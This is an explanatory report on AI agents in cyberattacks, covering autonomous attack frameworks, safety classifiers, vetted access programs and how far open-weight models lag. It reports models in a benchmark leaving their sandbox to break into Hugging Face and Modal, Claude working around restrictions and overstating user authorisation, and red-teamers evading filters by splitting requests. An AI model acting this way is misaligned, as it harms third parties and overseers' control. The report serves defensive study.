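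The Japanese security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found ARTEX on servers used to attack Japanese companies. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that about 20 targets were linked to one system and that eight companies disclosed leaks in September or October. Finding the program on an attacker's server doesn't establish which steps it carried out, and not every copy belongs to a criminal. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 exposed copies online, at least a tenth of them used alongside other malicious tools.

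The evidence of what the agents did is better in a case involving CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three attackers' servers that the security company TrendAI examined. On one, CyberStrikeAI divided the work, from the first scan to data theft and the final report, among 44 agents. In a short period in October, it tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, which TrendAI took as a sign that the platform, rather than an operator, produced the reports. TrendAI called the testing "validation activity", so the 19 reports are not evidence of 19 break-ins.

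People were in charge on the other two servers. One attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building during a 24-day campaign. The other, an experienced operator, used AI only to write tools and scripts. Even among cases that investigators single out because AI was involved, still only some attackers let agents run everything.

### Was exploit_agent the first?

The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) suggests a sudden change. Google said that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "for the first time". Ten weeks earlier, it had said it knew of no such case. According to CyberInsider, however, the September statement was about *zero-days*. exploit_agent starts from published patches, so it exploits N-days and does not fit that stricter description.

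Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company rated the threat "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. This is a weaker claim than the one in Otto's summary, that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Google also promoted its AI defence product in the announcement, so it had a commercial reason to stress how new the threat was.

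Other investigators had already seen agents at work without supervision:

- TrendAI (2026) reported in July that an agent had explored a victim's network and moved through it independently.
- That same month, investigators at the security company Hunt.io came across an agent mapping a government network on its own, which they describe in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026).
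- CloudSEK, another security company, described an operator who sent tasks to a group of agents over the messaging service Telegram. The agents then ran the whole intrusion unattended and sent back stolen passwords and keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

CloudSEK's case is the most serious challenge to Google's claim, since nobody seems to have approved the steps there either. exploit_agent may still be new in that it writes an exploit for a freshly patched flaw and then uses it without asking for approval. Many other attackers' agents relied on existing material. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a campaign in which AI organised the work, but the break-ins depended on conventional scripts, published exploit code and leaked passwords.

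Some agents had also begun to find their own targets. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent listed possible targets, looked up their vulnerabilities, obtained exploit tools and started attacks by itself, but the only confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand.

Automation can also let a human choose among victims after the break-ins instead of before. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for one published flaw and exploited it more than 900 times. The operator sorted through the victims only afterwards, to decide which were worth more effort.

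### What a worm could already do

Attacks that run without a human operator are much older than language models. A *worm* is a program that breaks into a computer, copies itself there and uses that copy to attack others. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one that spread across the early internet by exploiting several software flaws and guessing passwords. It did more harm than Morris apparently intended, because it kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier.

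Slammer had at least as little human direction as exploit_agent:

| Question | Slammer (2003) | GTG-1002 (2025) | exploit_agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone approve steps during the attack? | No | Yes, at a few points | No, according to Google |
| Did anyone choose the targets? | No, it tried random addresses | Yes | Probably, at least the country and kind of website |
| Did anyone want the attack? | Presumably its author | Yes | Yes |
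| Could it write a new exploit? | No | Yes | Yes |

People built, configured and started all three. If "autonomous" only means that nobody intervenes after the start, attackers reached that point decades ago.

As the last row shows, Slammer had one exploit for one flaw, so a patched machine was permanently immune. exploit_agent uses each new patch to develop further exploits, so an organisation that is safe this week may be exposed again next week. An agent can also respond to a failure, as the one in the toy server example did when its first input produced an error message. A worm would repeat the same error on every machine it tried unless its author had foreseen the problem.

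The Slammer worm fit into a single network packet and needed nothing from its author after release. An agent can adapt, but it needs a language model to do so, which is slow and expensive by comparison. If the model runs on a developer's service, the developer can stop the attack by closing the account, which wasn't possible with Slammer.

Attackers are trying to fix that weakness. exploit_agent could use local models. SiliconANGLE reports that a group with suspected links to China appears to have installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. With this setup, no AI developer sees the prompts, and the victim pays for the computing.

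### When nobody asked for an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym. OpenAI had asked the models to exploit flaws in the benchmark's programs, but they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion and published a detailed account covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of them unsuccessful. Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that an agent had also gained access to its platform through a customer's program. OpenAI counted four accounts involved, on four services.

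In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted anyone to attack it. That sets the incident apart from exploit_agent and from every worm whose author meant it to spread. People still created the conditions for the incident by giving capable models a hacking task and lowering the models' safeguards.

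A safeguard that judges requests has a chance of stopping exploit_agent, because somebody set the agent up to attack. That chance may be small, because software writes most of the requests once the system is running, and many of them would look like ordinary security work, as they did with GTG-1002.

In OpenAI's test, researchers asked for exploits against programs they were entitled to attack, so a filter that read the request would have been right to let it through. A limit on detailed answers would not have helped either, because the agents did the damage before they gave any final answer. A rule against destructive actions might also have missed the break-in. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noted that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

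The agents' actions amounted to an attack because of which machines they targeted. To catch this, a safeguard has to check each action against a list of machines the agent has permission to use. Someone can write a complete list in advance for a benchmark, but an agent doing ordinary work on the open internet has no such list, and the person who gave it the task may not know which sites it will need. Even in its own test, OpenAI apparently did not notice in time. According to Reuters, whose reporting Forlini cites, the company realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended.

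## Can a developer tell defensive work from an attack?

Suppose two people each give an agent the address of a server and ask whether it has the toy server's flaw. Both agents scan the machine, send the seven-byte message with the false length and receive a stranger's data. One user works for a security company that the server's owner has hired, and the other is a thief. The agents send identical commands and get identical replies, and neither has seen the contract that is the only difference between the two cases.

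### Permission is not in the data

An attacker can claim to have a contract just as a legitimate tester can, and the operators of GTG-1002 did so. The model can't check with the server's owner, and it can't tell a forged letter of authorisation from a real one.

Developers can train a model to be more sceptical, but progress is uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The card also reports rare cases during Anthropic's internal use in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised even though no user had lied to it.

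A developer could ask users to prove that they control a server, for example by placing a file on it containing a code that the developer supplies. Website owners already do something similar to get security certificates. This would stop the thief in the example, but it doesn't help when someone studies software on their own computer. Anyone may read the source code of curl or Firefox, and an honest researcher and a criminal can both build an exploit without touching anyone else's machine. They differ in what they do with the exploit afterwards, which the developer may not be able to see.

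### What developers watch instead

Developers can't check whether a user has permission, so they sort cybersecurity work by how much harm it could do and how often honest people need it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview sets out three categories. The company monitors them with *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity rather than its words.

| Category | Anthropic's description | Example | Mythos Preview, for vetted partners | Plan for generally released models |
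|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Harmless use is very rare | Developing computer worms | Monitored, not blocked | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Some harmless use, but attackers could do significant harm | Developing exploits | Monitored, not blocked | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Harmless use is frequent, with some potential for harm | Detecting vulnerabilities | Monitored, not blocked | No block announced |

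Anthropic could leave everything unblocked because it had vetted the partners. For Fable 5, which anyone can use, it sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the group determines whether the safeguards allow, monitor or block a request.

Fable 5.1 blocks the two riskier groups for ordinary users. It lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. The rule treats access to the source code as a rough sign of permission. That is reasonable for closed-source software, whose source code usually stays with its maker, but not for open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as maintainers can. The rule also hinders a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought, since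 the seller usually supplies only the compiled version.

In the first of two screening stages, a probe checks all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it sees as the route to widespread abuse.

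On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of failing. Tests by Xiao and colleagues showed that Opus 4.8 is much weaker at attack.

OpenAI's three classes of request, described earlier, are similar to Anthropic's but not identical. OpenAI classifies vulnerability research by agents as high-risk in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas Anthropic put vulnerability detection in the mildest of its three categories for Mythos Preview. So an honest researcher's access may depend on which company's model they use.

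OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model "to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity" (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had switched them off for the July test that ended in the break-in. The test could hardly have run with them on, because the models' assigned task was to build exploits. A classifier that can't detect authorisation would have blocked this authorised test just as it would block an attack.

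### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of all other sessions. These numbers are assumptions, not any company's figures. A million sessions would then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
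| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

share of flags that are attacks = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Only about one in 106 flags marks a real attack. Catching every attack would barely help, because it would add just five correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

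How much these false alarms matter depends on what the developer does after a flag. If it blocks every flagged session, it interrupts about 10,000 legitimate sessions to stop 95 attacks. If employees review each flag for ten minutes, they need almost 1,700 hours. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, as in the first stage at Anthropic, the false alarms use some computing and cause a short delay.

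### What more evidence can settle

A session with an agent contains many actions, so a developer can wait for several warning signs before it intervenes. Suppose that three checks look at different parts of a session, that each has the accuracy assumed above, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Checks that must all flag the session | Attacks flagged | Other sessions flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
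|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The price is nine more missed attacks, and more time for the attacker before anyone steps in.

Unfortunately, the checks tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who is paid to break into a network looks like an attacker at the first check and at the third. Suppose that 5,000 of the million sessions are authorised tests, and that every check flags them as often as it flags attacks. After three checks, the flagged sessions would include 86 attacks, about 4,290 authorised tests and almost nothing else. Only 2% would be attacks, and further checks of the same kind would not raise that share. More evidence of hacking helps distinguish security work from other uses of an AI model, but it doesn't show whether the hacking is authorised.

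Telling defensive work from an attack takes a different kind of evidence. A hired tester works from an agreed list of machines and has no reason to write ransom notes or to sort private data by its value to an intelligence service. Suppose one such sign appears in one attack in ten but in only one authorised test in 10,000. Among the flagged sessions, it would pick out about nine attacks and probably no tests. It would miss the other nine-tenths of attacks, so a developer needs many different signs, and several of them appear only late in an intrusion.

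Some signs of an attack are visible only across sessions or accounts, as when GTG-1002 split up its attacks. Investigators can link accounts that share a payment method or target the same victim. They can also ask an organisation whether it ordered a test, which a classifier cannot determine from traffic.

Anthropic supplements its real-time probes with monitoring and investigation after the fact, but these are slow. The company took up to two weeks to detect GTG-1002, while the criminal in Google's September case stole thousands of passwords in under six hours. Investigators can end a campaign and warn its victims, but they will often be too late to prevent the first break-in.

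Tests of Fable 5.1 show that telling defensive work from an attack depends heavily on context. Testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for published flaws. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked the requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, however, they got useful material by splitting the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

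Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, which would make these four cases less serious. But the cases also show a limit of account monitoring. If the second model belongs to another company or runs on the attacker's own computer, Fable's developer sees only the part of the work that looks harmless.

### Published rates

SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic then tested them against an automated attacker that was told when it was blocked and could go back and try another approach, for up to 400 turns. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and said it had seen no successful evasion on more complex and realistic ones.

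*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier stopped one known technique in more than 99% of cases. The US government had imposed export controls on the models because of that technique. The figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop techniques that nobody has reported yet.

Anthropic has also compared false alarms between models. In real cybersecurity sessions that a language model had classified as purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer sessions than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The company accepts the extra false alarms in exchange for a wider safety margin on a more capable model.

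Neither kind of result gives the share of flags that are correct, because that share also depends on how common attacks are in ordinary traffic. The test sets also have weaknesses. For its tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled sessions that its probes had already picked up, so attacks that the probes missed could not be included. The language model that sorted the sessions had no more access to anyone's contract than the classifiers did.

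Users have been less satisfied than these comparisons suggest. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that security researchers found Fable 5 blocking routine work such as code analysis. The article describes the filters as keyword-based, which doesn't match Anthropic's account of the classifiers, at least for Fable 5.1, but a researcher whose harmless request is blocked can't tell which kind of filter blocked it. Willison writes that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the Hugging Face intrusion and passed him to a less capable model.

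These complaints are consistent with the example of 5,000 authorised tests, where the first check has an overall false-alarm rate of only about 1.5% but flags 95% of the testers' sessions. Most customers would hardly notice such a classifier, but security professionals would encounter it all day.

### Locked out during an incident

The best-documented case of safeguards hindering defenders is Hugging Face's. After the July intrusion, its security team wanted to use language models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading models from commercial providers. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

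Hugging Face did not name the providers, though Fortune (2026) reports that the team had tried a model from one of the leading US companies. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The safeguards did not stop the investigation, though Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. Hugging Face is an AI company with the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, but a hospital or town council in the same position might have had no alternative. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real malicious material before an emergency and to keep a local model ready.

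This mistake should be easier to avoid than confusing a tester with an attacker. The responders' agents were reading a record of a past attack and didn't need to send anything to a target. A check of what the agents were doing, and to which machines, would have shown good reason to let them continue. A safeguard triggered by attack commands in the text will block the victim as well as the attacker. Limits on detail had the same weakness because they were also based on the text. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's classifier triggers less often on incident response than Fable 5's did.

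### Are the safeguards worth their cost?

The case for these classifiers is that they make the strongest models much harder to misuse without blocking most defensive work. An ordinary user of Fable 5.1 can scan source code and repair known flaws. The automated attacker succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Each blocked attempt also gives investigators a lead, and an attacker who has to try hundreds of times risks losing the account. Defenders who need to do more can apply for looser limits.

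Willison argues that the restrictions may make everyone less safe. He says that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 appear to have no comparable limits, and that users could probably remove any they did have. Attackers can therefore avoid the classifiers, while law-abiding defenders are still restricted by them. Hugging Face also noted that the attacker in its own case was "bound by no usage policy", but added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. That attacker was OpenAI's own models with the safeguards off, so the incident can't be used to judge how well those safeguards work against criminals.

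The strength of Willison's argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If an open-weight model can build the same exploit, blocking the request on a hosted model mostly inconveniences honest people. If it can't, the block keeps the exploit from many attackers until open-weight models catch up, which gives software makers time to repair flaws. The makers of exploit_agent could run local models but also used leading ones, which suggests that the gap still matters to attackers.

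A safeguard also has to improve as the model does. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, those attacks do little harm when the model can only write clumsy exploits, but much more when the model can take over a browser. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether attackers can misuse an AI system depends on what safeguards its developers build and how the developers test them. In the same essay, he announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

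Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to all users with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The pause applies to new models, so Fable 5.2 remains available. Anthropic evidently trusts its filters with the current model but not yet with the next one. Waiting avoids misuse of the next model, but it also denies access to volunteers and small companies that would have used it to find flaws in their own software.

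## Does restricting access to the strongest models work?

If a developer can't tell a hired tester from a thief by watching their agents, it can check who each user is before the work begins. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this before loosening their limits for security professionals.

Vetting can also make classifiers more accurate for everyone else. In the earlier example, 5,000 authorised tests caused so many false alarms that only 2% of the flags were correct, even after three checks. If vetted testers ran 4,900 of those tests under looser rules, the same checks would flag 86 attacks and about 86 tests among the remaining sessions, so half of the flags would be correct. This assumes that no attacker passes the vetting.

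### From invitations to applications

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

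Anthropic expected partners to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join at one of three levels. Teams that qualify get Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less. The Glasswing members moved into a level called Specialized Access. Within six months, Anthropic had gone from mainly inviting participants to taking applications.

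### Three answers to the same user

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the answers differ at each level. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and then asks to try it on a live server.

| Access | Who gets it | Write the exploit | Try it on a live server |
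|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Blocked, or a safe completion that offers a version scanner and similar tools | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Writes the exploit and a practice server to test it on | Declines and suggests a safer check |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, at first people who protect critical infrastructure | Not shown | Prepares the attack and tests it on the practice server |

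Vetted defenders at the middle level can also analyse malicious software, take compiled programs apart and check patches. OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. When GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared in May 2026, it was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI had made it more permissive and more capable by late June, and it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

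Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have also had to turn on stronger account protection, which makes vetted accounts harder for criminals to take over. A company can instead confirm that its own login system resists phishing.

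None of these checks shows who owns the live server in the example, so a vetted tester could still attack a machine without permission. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, writing that broader access depends on more confidence in "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized".

### When does a model count as dangerous?

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models need extra safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of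 attack given only a general goal.

Both levels are defined by the work a model automates. In biology, a model reaches the same framework's High level if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The criteria differ because a biological attacker still has to do physical work.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set two thresholds for cybersecurity, one for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations and one for models that could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic instead promised to investigate models' ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, and named tiered access as a possible response.

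A threshold based on what a model can automate suits agents, because a model can cross it without explaining anything to its user. But Lbath and colleagues point out that developers run most of the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

### What people can use without vetting

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The model came close to Mythos Preview in the UK government's first tests, and Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and with them on it built no exploits in ExploitGym.

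Later releases followed the same pattern. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but people can seldom use them to build exploits. The two companies have largely moved from withholding whole models to restricting some uses.

The Chinese company Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

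These protections did little in outside tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated cases but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

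Even a well-protected open-weight model would be hard to control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or take the model back. Users can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

Comparisons between open and closed models usually leave out safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were off. That is the right way to compare ability, but unvetted users can't get those versions. If they want an exploit, a slightly weaker model that will build one may be more useful to them than a stronger model that refuses.

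### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived about three months later. In Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

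Partners first used Mythos Preview only four months before GLM-5.3 came out. By other measures, open-weight models are further behind. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from cybersecurity benchmarks.

| What the comparison measures | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for browser-engine flaws (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 4 months |
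| Short security tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| An attack on a simulated company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Twelve benchmarks (Lbath and colleagues) | Record-setting models since 2024 | About 8 months |
| First documented expert-level searches of real software without human help (Lbath and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 14 months |

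The shortest delay comes from comparing two models on one kind of task, which GLM-5.3 does well. With a different test, the delay can even disappear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Z.ai's own figures for CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

The gap is larger on long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's short tasks, and CAISI (2026) independently found that it matched Opus 4.6 in overall cyber ability. But in a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly over a long task. AISI also had fewer networks than short tasks, so the larger gap is less certain.

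Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 multistage attacks, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Pogorelec reports that closed models began a similar progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The eight-month figure from the twelve benchmarks also covers a longer period, back to 2024, when open-weight models were probably further behind. AISI measured delays of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. If the gap is closing, an average over the whole period will overstate the current delay. Lbath and colleagues give an uncertainty range of about 5 to 10 months for their own estimate.

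An open-weight model counted towards the 14-month figure only once somebody had built a scaffold for it, run it on real software, had the findings checked and published the result. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat 14 months as an upper limit on the delay, since attackers have no reason to publish what they do.

Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that someone had deliberately added to open-source code, the model had often memorised the original. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. Closed models also use memorised code, so the scores are less reliable, but it's unclear whether they favour open or closed models.

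Restricted models have an estimated lead of about four months in building exploits. This is the best current estimate because it comes from directly comparing a restricted model with one that anybody can download. For a complete attack on a network, a lead of six to eight months is more plausible. Both leads are short, and the next restricted model may not stay ahead for as long.

### What a few months are worth

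Supporters want restriction to give defenders time to find and repair the most exposed flaws before attackers have similar tools, so it doesn't have to be permanent. Their best evidence is that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Finding a flaw early only helps if somebody also fixes it early. Lbath and colleagues examined reports sent through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Among flaws that the makers fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days, depending on the year. A rough measure of how long defenders can usefully search is:

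useful search time = head start − time to fix

With a head start of four months (about 120 days), defenders have between 1 and 24 days to search for flaws and report them. A flaw reported later will more likely than not still be open when the attackers' model arrives. With a head start of eight months (about 240 days), defenders have between 121 and 144 days, which is at least six times as long.

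Companies that repair their own software can move faster. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws in reports that credited an AI system. At that pace, even the shorter head start would leave roughly three months to search for flaws. After scanning their own code, three large vendors shipped many times more fixes than before.

Open-source projects that receive reports from outsiders do much worse at fixing flaws. By November, maintainers had fixed 25% of the findings that Anthropic sent after an outside firm's review and 5% of those it sent directly. Some reports were recent or described minor flaws, so these shares will probably rise. Still, a head start seems to help most when the organisation with the model also controls the code. Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to search their most exposed code first. They present this advice as their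 own deduction, and nobody has tested it.

A head start protects less against slow updates or flaws in new code. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Xiao and colleagues had shown in June that Mythos Preview could exploit the same delay. Defenders with an even stronger model get another head start, but they must search, repair and update again.

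### The case against restriction

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few companies. Glasswing's launch partners were indeed mostly very large companies, and Hugging Face's investigators had to turn to GLM-5.2 when safeguards on commercial models blocked their work.

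Public records suggest that vetting could exclude many useful people. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits for vulnerabilities disclosed in the first ten months of 2026 went to people or groups with no earlier credits. A developer that relies on a professional record would have little to judge these newcomers by. However, some of them probably used no AI, and others evidently succeeded with public models. Anthropic's October expansion should give more people access, but they still have to qualify.

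Critics also doubt that restriction prevents much harm. One argument, reported by Epoch AI, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence against restriction, because the public could use GPT-5.5 only with its safeguards on.

GLM-5.3 is a better test. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it more than a month after its release. That makes an immediate wave of disasters unlikely, but a month is short, and investigators often can't identify the model behind an attack. In the South Korean bank case, though, the attacker's files suggest that the attacker used GLM-5.3 in at least some sessions.

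Supporters also have a gap in their evidence. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect of identity checks on misuse and rated the evidence for access controls as weak. The checks may still work. A developer can count the applicants it turns away, but it can't see what they would have done with access or what they do elsewhere. If a rejected attacker downloads GLM-5.3 instead, even a perfect identity check prevents only the attacks that GLM-5.3 can't carry out.

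## Do public records show a change in flaws and attacks?

A well-documented case such as GTG-1002 shows that an attack is possible, but not how common such attacks are. Investigators publish the cases they find striking, and AI developers mostly see what happens on their own services. Totals are a better guide to whether AI agents have changed computer security as a whole. Public records list far more flaws for 2026 than for 2025, and more that attackers used. By the summer, the usual time before a flaw was repaired or attacked had hardly changed.

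### Twice as many known flaws

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 it gained in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every class of flaw, but two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue them: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

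A new record means that somebody has found and disclosed a flaw, which may have been in the software for years. More records can therefore be good news if repairs follow.

The number of flaw records that software makers issue for their own products rose by a factor of 2.8, after rising by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. The number from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, rose by a factor of only 1.6. Makers already had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues think makers have gained the most from AI discovery of flaws so far.

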